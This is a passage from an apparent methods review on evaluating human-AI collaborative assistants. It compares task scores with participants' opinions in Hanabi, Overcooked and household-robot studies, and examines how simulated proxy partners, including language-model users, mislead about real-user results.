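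Open comments are best for finding out why people liked or disliked an agent. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, had 25 people play Overcooked with four agents, and some complained that the weaker ones "just stood around the onions and did nothing." Counting comments is a poor way to measure which agent people preferred, because talkative people write more of them. Comments can also be about something other than help, such as "Oh man I never laughed so much in my life," which one participant wrote in the study by Strouse and colleagues.

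### What the questions ask

Published questionnaires mix questions about help with questions about the agent's behavior and about whether people liked it:

| Wording | Study | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot successfully assisted me with the task" | Erickson and colleagues | help |
| "The agent is contributing to the success of the team" | Siu and colleagues | help |
| "The agent frequently got in my way" | Zhang and colleagues | hindrance |
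| "The agent adapted to me when making decisions" | Zhang and colleagues | behavior |
| "I understand the agent's intentions" | Siu and colleagues | behavior |
| "The agent's behavior was frustrating" | Zhang and colleagues | liking |
| "Overall, I enjoyed playing with the agent" | Zhang and colleagues | liking |

None of the seven questions that Zhang and colleagues asked is directly about help. The closest is whether the agent got in the way, but an agent that stayed in a corner would score well on that. Participants had to guess when rating whether the agent "adapted to me", since they can't easily tell whether the agent adjusted to them or they adjusted to it. They also rated whether the agent was consistent, which can be praise or criticism, because an agent that always blocks the same doorway is consistent.

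The statement "Successfully assisted me" is about help but doesn't specify a comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues used a better question in their Minecraft study, asking whether people preferred building with the assistant to building alone. A household study could use the statements "I had less to do than I would have had alone" and "I would rather have done this alone." Someone who agreed with both would be reporting that the robot did some of the work but wasn't worth having around.

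Some statements should be negative, such as "I do not trust the agent", to catch people who agree with everything. The researcher then has to reverse those answers before averaging them with the others.

Adding survey questions doesn't always produce more information. The best agent in the study by Sarkar and colleagues came first on every question. It may have been better in every way, or people may have formed one overall impression and answered every question from it. If the answers to all the questions are almost perfectly correlated, the team can drop most of the questions next time.

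### Similar scores, different opinions

The best-known disagreement between scores and opinions comes from Hanabi. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two programs. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game by a method meant to keep it from forming conventions that a new partner wouldn't know. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. They didn't tell participants which program was which, and they counterbalanced the order.

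Scores with the two programs did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and thought it was the better player. Of eight direct comparisons, only the one about mental workload showed no clear preference.

The study had 29 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference in scores smaller than about half a standard deviation, and the two programs may not have been equally good. But such a difference can't explain some participants' preferences. One participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot, yet gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

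MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news article about the study, reports that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned program, Other-Play. The ratings after each game were more mixed. The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while the 10 novices rated the two about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that an unpredictable partner keeps experts from using what they know. They cite the fact that experience was significantly correlated with score for SmartBot (.25) but not for Other-Play (.19), but the difference between these correlations is too small to support their explanation.

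*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study by the same group, with 241 people and eight Hanabi programs. People rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally, and some learned programs were among the most popular. So the 2021 result doesn't show that people dislike learned partners in general. The preference for SmartBot might disappear just from having fewer experts in the sample.

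The weak link between scores and opinions reappeared. The correlation between team score and rated teamwork was .35, or .20 when a program that played at random was excluded, so score accounted for about 12% and 4% of the variation in ratings. In 2021, the correlation between score and ratings of the team's play was about .28. Luck partly explains the weak link, because the order of the cards limits how many points a Hanabi team can get. If a player rates a partner highly after a bad deal, the rating may be a fairer measure of the partner than the score is.

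In Overcooked, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* reports a similar mismatch between performance and opinion. One agent had trained with a model of human players, and another in a group of 32 agents that all learned together. People delivered about as many dishes with either, but they significantly preferred the agent trained with the human model (p = .003). The study doesn't establish why, but that agent may have moved in ways that people found easier to predict.

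Strouse and colleagues' own agent shows the reverse. It delivered far more dishes than the agent trained with a human model (p < .001), but people preferred it only narrowly (p = .047). In two of the five kitchens, people sometimes preferred other agents, although none of those agents clearly outscored it there. The extra deliveries evidently didn't impress people much, even though each one earned them 10 cents.

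In other studies, scores and opinions agree. The agents developed by Zhang and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and Sarkar and colleagues each had the highest score in its study and the best ratings for coordination or adaptability. The gap in scores can be large, as in the study by Sarkar and colleagues, where the best agent averaged 3.68 and the next best 2.48. People can probably notice a gap of that size while they play, but a smaller one may matter less to them than how the agent behaves.

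### Warm and competent partners

Psychologists have found that people quickly judge strangers on two qualities, warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend). McKee and colleagues tested whether people judge AI agents the same way, using a game called Coins. Each of the two players has a color, and both can collect coins of either color. In the standard version, a player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's color, the other player loses two.

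The researchers trained selfish agents and considerate ones, then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its actions. People saw the considerate agents as warmer and the unaltered ones as more competent. They preferred both considerate agents to both selfish ones. Among the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, so competence counted against an agent that took their coins.

Part of this preference is self-interest, since a less skilled agent takes fewer of the player's coins. But people's ratings of warmth and competence helped predict their preferences even after accounting for the score. The ratings were also better than the score at predicting who chose to play again with the same agent, so the effect isn't limited to questionnaire answers.

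It is less clear how much warmth matters for an assistant. In Coins, a player can gain by hurting the other, so it matters whose side a partner is on. In Overcooked and most housework, both players have the same goal, but an assistant that ignores a person's hints or undoes their work may still seem to be on the wrong side, even if it is only confused.

McKee and colleagues measured warmth by asking how "warm" and how "well-intentioned" each agent was and averaging the answers, with a reliability of .93. By the formula above, the two answers correlated at about .87, so a study short of time could ask only one of these questions.

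### Why opinions and scores come apart

Frustration is the best-supported explanation for the Hanabi result of 2021. Each hint uses up one of a limited number of tokens, and players watched Other-Play ignore their hints. After several ignored hints, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Some players reported a low mental workload because they had given up on working with the program. A low workload rating can therefore mean either that an assistant is easy to work with or that the person has stopped trying, and researchers need the person's comments to tell which.

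Politeness to the experimenter can't explain that result, because participants didn't know which program the researchers expected to win, and they preferred the one expected to lose. Politeness is more likely to bias opinions when participants try only one assistant and its designer is in the room, as in many trials of caregiving robots.

Novelty also does little to explain why a participant prefers one of two equally new agents, though it could raise the ratings of both compared with working alone or with a familiar caregiver. In the Coins studies, people who met the same agent three times gave it fairly similar ratings each time. First impressions therefore seem to settle within minutes, but the studies don't show whether they would last for a month.

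People may also give an assistant credit for effort they can see. A robot that bustles around the living room could seem more helpful than one that empties the dishwasher out of sight in the kitchen. This probably matters little in Overcooked or Hanabi, where both players can see every move. Researchers using a simulated home could test for this effect by having the robot do the same work in the participant's room for half of the tasks and in another room for the rest, then comparing the ratings.

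Finally, people may not know how they would have done alone. The woman in the example remembers that the robot put away three objects, but she has no direct experience of finishing 2.5 minutes sooner without it. Hanabi studies can't show whether people misjudge this, because nobody can play the game alone. Researchers with a solo baseline can check by asking people, before they see any times, how long they think the task would have taken them without help. If most guess 15 minutes when their solo time is 10, they are wrong to believe the robot saved time, although they may still have good reasons to like it.

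### Which kind should come first

People who put performance first can argue that an assistant exists to get something done, and that users can't see everything that matters. A person may not notice that the robot is slowing them down, or that it put the medicine in the wrong cupboard. Ratings are also a risky target for developers, because it may be easier to make a robot charming than useful.

The argument for measuring opinion is that someone who dislikes an assistant will switch it off, and then it saves no time. Siu and colleagues add that experts are likely to be the first users in many workplaces, and experts were the ones who disliked Other-Play. Only the user can say whether four fewer actions are worth 2.5 extra minutes. Some users of feeding robots thought control over the meal was worth a much longer wait.

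Much of this disagreement goes away once a team says exactly what it is claiming. If the claim is that a robot saves time, the main measure has to be how long the task takes with the robot compared with working alone, and ratings cannot replace it. If the claim is that people will want the robot, the best measure is whether they choose to keep using it when they could work alone. A claim that the robot "helps" is too vague to test, and teams making it are the most tempted to choose a flattering measure.

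Good performance and favorable opinions should not outweigh serious harm. A robot that sometimes hits people in the face is not a good assistant, even if it is fast and popular. The team should set a limit for harm in advance and report any harm separately.

### Reporting both

To avoid choosing the flattering result afterward, a team should name one main measure of performance and one of opinion in its analysis plan, and write down what it will conclude if they disagree. For example, if people are slower with the robot but choose to keep it, the team might plan to report that people like the robot and state the lost time in the same sentence. The results for all other questions go in an appendix, including those that showed no effect.

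People should rate the assistant's help before they see their times, or some will base their rating only on the result. This isn't possible in a game that shows the score on screen, so researchers should expect scores and ratings to agree somewhat more there.

Separate averages can also hide who benefited. Suppose 40 people work alone and with a robot, then choose how to do the next task:

| | Chose the robot | Chose to work alone |
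|---|---|---|
| Faster with the robot | 14 | 10 |
| Slower with the robot | 12 | 4 |

The robot made 24 people (60%) faster, and 26 (65%) chose it, but only 14 (35%) were both faster with the robot and chose it. The 10 who were faster with it but chose to work alone are worth interviewing first, because they can explain what the timing missed. The 12 who were slower with the robot and still chose it may value the saved effort, or they may not have noticed the delay. Their guesses about their solo times would help show which.

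## Why scores with simulated partners and with people differ

Most published scores for trained assistants come from games in which a program played the person's role. The solo time, the share of the work and the number of collisions therefore all depend on how that program behaves. If it behaves unlike any real user, even a well-chosen measure can produce misleading results.

### How researchers build a proxy partner

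Carroll and colleagues used behavior cloning, which trains a model to imitate people from recordings of their play. For each Overcooked kitchen, they randomly split the recorded games into two halves, then cloned one model from the first half to train their assistant and another from the second half to test it. Without the split, the assistant would have practiced with the same model later used to test it. Each clone is a small network that takes 64 numbers describing the situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion and to the other player, and gives a probability for each of the six possible actions. The researchers trained five networks on each half and picked one by hand. For testing, they chose a network that scored slightly higher than the training model, because clones usually play worse than the people they copy.

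About eight games per kitchen is very little data, and some proxies are trained on even less. Zhang and colleagues cloned their test proxies from 30% of the same recordings, which is five games for most kitchens and three for Forced Coordination. The "human proxy" for Forced Coordination is therefore based on the play of at most six people.

Researchers without recordings can train a population of agents and withhold some of them from the assistant until the test. Puig and colleagues tested their household robots with ten simulated partners, six learned and four scripted. Each robot had already met about a third of the ten in training, so its score with "unfamiliar" partners somewhat overstates how well it works with new ones. A population can also be less varied than its size suggests, because some agents may behave almost identically. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents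 in several training populations act in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identical behavior. In one population of eight, two agents differed by only 0.005 in Forced Coordination, compared with 0.200 for the population as a whole, so it had about seven distinct members.

A planner needs neither recordings nor training partners. You, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, calculated what a person would do if that person could also control the robot. This gives every action a value, and the simulated user then picks actions at random with probabilities proportional to

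e<sup>value / *T*</sup>

The temperature *T* sets how erratic the user is. If one action is worth a point more than the only alternative, the user picks it 97% of the time when *T* is 0.3 and 88% of the time when *T* is 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a Minecraft builder with recordings of five people. The table shows how much of a house four of the models finished when building alone:

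| Builder | After 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |
| Trained only to finish the house (PPO) | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Trained only to finish the house (AlphaZero) | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behavior cloning | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Behavior cloning with search | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |

The two models trained only to finish the house built far too fast and predicted people badly. Even the better one typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 1 in 900 (assuming the published figures use natural logarithms). The clone gave it about 1 in 7, which is good for a game with over 20,000 possible actions, but it built much too slowly. Small errors put it in situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. A clone that makes a mistake on one step in 100 has only a 37% chance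 of completing 100 steps without one.

The last model looks several moves ahead but favors moves that the clone predicts are likely. It predicts single actions almost as well as the clone and builds at nearly human speed, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train and test their assistant. A proxy can therefore predict single actions well and still fail over a whole task, so researchers should check both.

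The newest method is to use a language model to simulate the user. Chang and colleagues did this for their household chore tasks, using the larger of their two models.

### Four things a proxy can get right or wrong

Whether a proxy is "accurate" depends on what a researcher wants to know. Suppose a laboratory measures how many steps a chore takes:

| | With a proxy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1,000 | 1,500 |
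| With assistant A | 800 | 1,400 |
| With assistant B | 900 | 1,600 |

Tests with the simulated partner rank the assistants correctly, since A beats B in both columns. But people need many more steps than the simulated partner in every row, and the difference between the assistants is 200 steps with people compared with 100 in simulation. The simulated results are also right that A helps, but they wrongly show B helping when it actually slows people down.

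A correct ranking is enough to choose between two versions of an assistant, but advertising a time saving requires knowing how long tasks take with and without the assistant. Papers often validate a proxy for one of these purposes and then use it for another, most often by treating a correct ranking as evidence that the assistant helps.

### The same winner, by a smaller margin

In Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study, tests with a simulated partner correctly predicted how the agents would rank with people. In simulation, agents that had trained only with other agents struggled to match a simple agent that imitated human play, while the agent trained with a human model did much better. With people, the agent trained with a human model still came first overall, but its lead was smaller. We can't tell exactly how much smaller, because people played with slightly older versions of the agents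 than those in the published simulations.

Before recruiting anyone, Carroll and colleagues paired their clones with copies of themselves. Most of the clones scored about as well as average people in three kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where the agent trained with a human model later failed to beat its rivals when playing with people. Comparing the proxy's own score with that of human pairs takes an afternoon, and here it would have shown which simulated results to doubt.

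The researchers also trained an agent with the test proxy itself, to see how well an agent could do with a perfect model of its partner. The gap between this agent's score and that of the agent trained on the other half of the recordings shows how much an imperfect model lowers the score. But the estimate is too low for real users, because two clones made by the same method from the same pool of players probably resemble each other more than either resembles a new person.

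More recent studies also found that the same assistant did best with simulated partners and with people. Zhang and colleagues' agent came first with unfamiliar agents, with cloned proxies and with 73 people, although the people played in only two of the five kitchens. In Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated builder needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with the new one. People also found the imitation-trained assistant nearly useless and the new one helpful. These proxies all distinguished between assistants that performed very differently, and large differences are the easiest to detect.

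### Robots that failed with programs but not with people

Puig and colleagues report a much larger mismatch. The robot trained with a single partner succeeded in 98.5% of tasks with that partner but only 51% with the ten test partners. The robot trained with three scripted partners succeeded in 72% of tasks with the test partners. Both robots succeeded every time when they worked with people.

| Robot | Success, simulated partners | Success, people | Relative efficiency, simulated partners | Relative efficiency, people |
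|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one partner | 51% | 100% | 106% | 134% |
| Trained with three partners | 72% | 100% | 102% | 123% |

The simulated scores were at the wrong level on both measures. In simulation, the robots also appeared to save hardly any time, but they actually saved people a good deal of it.

Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can indicate how assistants will rank with people, because the two robots came in the same order on efficiency in simulation and with people. This is weak evidence, since two robots would be in the same order half the time by chance. The simulated difference was only four percentage points, much smaller than the variation in the results, and the difference in steps with people was not quite significant either. A team that had looked at success instead of efficiency would have chosen the other robot, which was probably slower with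 people.

The single-partner robot's efficiency was 106% with the test partners, 134% with people and 159% with its training partner. People probably adapted partly to the behavior the robot had learned to expect.

### A forecast that held for one set of chores

The household study by Chang and colleagues is the best test in this group of how well simulated partners stand in for people. It has solo baselines both in simulation and with people, and it uses two robots and two sets of 1,000 tasks. In the simulated solo baseline, a language model did the chores alone.

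| Tasks | Robot's model | Relative efficiency, simulated partner | Relative efficiency, people | Success, simulated partner | Success, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | larger | 76% | 71% | 73% | 91% |
| First set | smaller | 78% | 88% | 70% | 92% |
| Second set | larger | 78% | 97% | 63% | 87% |
| Second set | smaller | 76% | 116% | 51% | 87% |

On the first set, the proxy correctly predicted that both robots would slow people down, but it did not predict the difference between them. In simulation, the teams were within 2% of each other, while people needed 19% fewer steps with the smaller model than with the larger one.

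On the second set, the simulation again predicted that both robots would slow the work down, but people were faster with the smaller model than alone. In simulation, the two models again took nearly the same number of steps, but the larger one succeeded more often, 63% to 51%. With people, their success rates were equal.

Differences in the solo baseline explain much of the failed forecast. Working alone, the language model that simulated the user needed only 4% more steps on the second set of tasks than on the first, while people needed 29% more. The simulated user therefore had less to gain from a helper. A laboratory would miss this kind of error if it tested its simulated user only with an assistant.

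Even where simulation correctly predicted a slowdown, the cause may have been different with people. In simulation, the share of actions that achieved nothing rose from 5% for one player to 21% for a team with the larger model, because the two often repeated each other's work. With people, it rose only from 9% to 12%, and much of the lost time was probably spent waiting for a slow robot. There is no reason to expect two different causes to produce the same slowdown on other tasks.

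Task offloading, the share of the work done by the robot, differed most between simulation and tests with people. The robot with the larger model did 60% of the work in simulation but 16% with people. In simulation, the same language model controlled both characters, so the two were equally capable. When two people shared the chores, the one controlling the robot did 59%. A share near 60% therefore seems to be typical of these tasks when the players are about equally capable, and it is a poor guide to how much work a robot would take off someone more capable than itself. The smaller model did 26% of the work with people, but the published analysis doesn't give its offloading figure in simulation.

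### When people score lower

People don't always do better than simulated users. You et al. tested three robots that help to repair devices on a grid of 12 squares. The person has to fetch a part from a toolbox, then both players have to stand at the broken device to repair it. The researchers planned each robot's behavior for a simulated user with a different temperature, then tested all three robots with ten people and with simulated users whose temperature was 0.5.

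| Robot planned for | Success, simulated users | Success, people | Average points, simulated users | Average points, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a nearly perfect user (*T* = 0) | 14% | 16% | −145 | −55 |
| a somewhat erratic user (*T* = 0.3) | 79% | 81% | −1 | −21 |
| a more erratic user (*T* = 0.5) | 87% | 75% | 10 | −34 |

The two better robots scored fewer points with people than in simulation, and their order was reversed. The robot planned for *T* = 0.5 had an advantage in simulation because the simulated users had the same temperature. You et al. take the reversal as a sign that *T* = 0.3 models people better. This is plausible, but each robot played only 80 rounds with people, so the difference between success rates of 81% and 75% is about five rounds. The first robot clearly did badly with people, as it had in simulation, and none of the ten people chose it as the most comfortable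 partner.

People lost points partly because the test gave them different information from the simulated users. Nobody told them how the scoring worked, so they didn't know they would lose points for waiting or walking into the edge of the grid. They could, however, see the whole map, while the simulated users saw only their own square. People also made more mistakes in the early rounds. A team that wants to compare simulated users with people should give both the same view and the same rules, and let people practice first.

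You et al. write that people scored lower than simulated partners with all three robots, but their figures show people scoring much higher with the worst one. Perhaps people stopped moving once they saw that the robot was stuck, since waiting lowers the score less than moving does.

### What people do that proxies don't

The largest difference is that people make up for a partner's failures. They take another route when the robot blocks a door, and do its half of the job when it fails to. This raises success rates and narrows the gap between assistants. Suppose one assistant fails in 10% of tasks and another in 40% when the partner can't recover from failures. If a person can fix nine in ten of those failures, success rises from 90% to 99% with the first and from 60% to 96% with the second, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to three. Because fixing failures takes time and effort, a bad assistant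 in a test with people should affect the number of steps, the person's own actions and the ratings more than the success rate.

Proxies also get stuck in ways that people don't. The clones in Overcooked sometimes walked into the other player over and over, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. Without such a rule, a test can end up measuring whether the assistant happens to free its partner. But the rule also keeps the proxy moving when a real player might stand and think. In a separate test, where both players chose their actions without any randomness, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, and the low score reflected the loop more than the quality of the assistant's planning.

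An assistant can also get stuck when a person does something no simulated partner did. In the repair game, people often forgot to fetch the part and had to go back for it. The robot whose plan was made for a nearly perfect user had no response to this and froze.

Delay is easy to leave out of a simulation, and the simulated tests by Chang and colleagues did not penalize slow answers. This problem comes from the software rather than from the use of simulated partners. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), the simulator for cooking, housework and phone settings, converts each delay into simulated time. In its household tasks, each tick stands for 1.2 seconds, and the user walks one meter per tick. An answer that takes 4.55 seconds, as in the study by Chang and colleagues, would arrive four ticks later, when the user may be four meters away. An answer that takes 0.53 seconds would arrive after one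 tick.

People also vary more than the models that simulate them. The robots in *Assistive VR Gym* did better with people after the researchers gave the simulated patients a wider range of bodies. In Overcooked, some people blocked a doorway just to see what would happen, which a cloned player never does. A person may also go from beginner to fairly good within ten minutes, while a cloned player doesn't learn during a game.

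Finally, assistants and their simulated partners often have too much in common. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant with the same simulated builder it had trained with. They also paired assistants with unfamiliar simulated builders, and most still helped. Chang and colleagues used the same language model for the robot and its partner. In both studies, part of the score may come from how well the assistant fits that particular partner, and it won't fit a stranger as well.

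### Language models as users

A cloned player is limited to the behavior in its recordings, while a language model can also produce questions, objections to advice and changes of plan. This makes a language model the obvious stand-in for the user when testing assistants that talk. *Interactive Visual Gym* tests assistants that watch someone work and give advice. Its simulated users have 81 possible personalities, which combine three levels each of skill, trust in AI, speed and tolerance for interruptions. The software also takes over the simulated user's actions at a set point in the task to introduce mistakes, such as skipping a step or serving raw food.

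These simulated users have information that real people often lack. They receive a description of the objects around them, so they don't have to recognize anything by sight, while a real cook may skip a step because he can't tell whether the meat is done. When the software makes a simulated user commit an error, it also tells the user that the error is a test for the assistant, and the user then judges whether the assistant identified it correctly. Real people usually don't know that they have made a mistake, which is why they need help, and some will argue when the assistant corrects them.

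The best assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, helped simulated users finish 53.5% of the tasks in time. That figure depends on how many mistakes the researchers scheduled, so it can't predict how many real people would finish in time. It is more useful for comparing assistants that faced the same mistakes.

In the study with people, the benchmark's measure of interaction quality agreed with participants' preferences 78.5% of the time. If each comparison was between two assistants, guessing would have given 50%. If the errors are random, the majority result from five independent comparisons of the same two assistants would be right 93% of the time. But if the measure consistently gives a certain style, such as short answers, too high a score, more comparisons won't help. Researchers can check for such a bias by seeing whether the disagreements have anything in common.

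The 78.5% is also evidence about the scoring, not the simulated users. Two language models score the quality of each of the assistant's replies against a list of criteria. Their judgments about which reply was better could match people's even if no real user would have asked the question. If simulated users ask more questions than people do, an assistant that speaks only when asked could seem attentive in simulation but fail to warn a quiet person whose onions are about to burn.

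Any such mismatch is more serious when an assistant is trained with simulated users, since the assistant may learn to suit only them. *Interactive Visual Gym* trained a small assistant with one language model as the user. The assistant's rate of finishing in time rose by 8.9 percentage points with that user, but by only 3.3 in a separate test with a newer version of the same model. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but if changing the model's version can remove more than half of the gain, replacing the simulated user with a person could remove all of it.

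Other recent checks of how realistically language models simulate people have been narrow. Ma and colleagues checked habits and needs, but a model with realistic habits may still be more or less patient than a real person.

### What proxies are good for

Simulated partners let researchers test many more versions of an assistant than they could with people. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for their imitation-trained assistant. If 16 people had tried each version, they would have had to build 8,640 houses. Researchers can also use simulated partners to test dangerous situations, repeat a game exactly and find crude faults before taking up participants' time. In the repair game, one robot failed six times in seven with simulated users, so there was little need to have ten people rate it.

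Simulated partners aren't always faster than people. In the simulated tests by Chang and colleagues, one chore with the larger model took 36 minutes on two powerful processors because the software had to wait for both players' decisions. People finished a chore in three to five minutes. The simulation could still run overnight and on many machines at once, and computing costs have fallen a lot since 2024, but a laboratory should compare costs before assuming that a language-model user is cheaper than a person.

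The case against using proxies as final evidence is that they have been wrong on all four points, sometimes in the assistant's favor and sometimes not. They overstated how much work a household robot would take over and understated how much time other robots would save. Correcting for the error in one study would therefore increase the error in another.

When a team uses a proxy to choose which assistants to test with people, the study will expose a bad assistant that the proxy passed, but nobody will find out if the proxy rejected a good one. Good assistants could easily have been rejected this way in simulated homes. A team choosing by simulated success would have dropped the single-partner robot of Puig and colleagues, which was probably the faster of the two with people. On the second set of chores, the team would also have dropped the smaller model of Chang and colleagues, the only one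 that saved people any time.

A filter should therefore remove only clear failures. A team that can test six assistants with people could take four from the top of the proxy's ranking and choose the other two at random from the rest. If one of those two does well, the team learns that its filter is too strict.

### Checking a proxy before trusting it

A small study of four or five assistants can show a laboratory what its simulated partner is suitable for. The laboratory should first compare the partner itself with recordings of people, to see whether it works about as fast, stands still as often, speaks as often and makes the same kinds of mistakes. The recordings should come from people whose games weren't used to build the partner. Some should show people working with an assistant, because people behave differently with a machine than with each other.

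The assistants should range widely in quality. One should do nothing, to show whether the proxy and people agree on which assistants are better than no help. Another should be poor, and at least two should be serious candidates. If the candidates differ in speed, the simulation has to account for their delays.

Before anyone plays, the team writes down what the proxy predicts about the level, the differences, the ranking and whether each assistant helps. People then do the same tasks with the same information, the same time limit and the same scoring. The results might look like this:

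| Assistant | Relative efficiency, proxy | Relative efficiency, people |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Moves at random | 80% | 93% |
| Last year's version | 95% | 108% |
| New version, slow model | 120% | 104% |
| New version, fast model | 118% | 125% |

Five assistants form ten pairs, and the proxy puts seven of those pairs in the right order. Two of the three errors involve the slow model, probably because the simulation left out its delay. The team can fix that before running the proxy again. In the third error, the proxy did worse with last year's version than with no help, while people did better, and they may have learned to work around its faults. Until the team fixes this, it shouldn't use the proxy to decide whether an assistant helps, though it could still use the proxy to reject an assistant that moves at random.

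Testing more assistants makes it less likely that a useless proxy will rank them all correctly by luck. The chance is 50% with two assistants, 17% with three, 4% with four and under 1% with five. If the results with people don't clearly separate two assistants, that pair should count neither for nor against the proxy. The study also needs enough participants to separate the other pairs, or the team will be checking the proxy against noise.

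If the team changes the proxy to fit these results, it needs to test the changed version with at least one new assistant. It also has to keep the proxy out of training, because an assistant that has practiced with the proxy may score better with it than with people. Each later study with people should compare its results with the proxy's predictions again, because a proxy that correctly ranked five clumsy robots may be no use for ranking five good ones, which differ in subtler ways.
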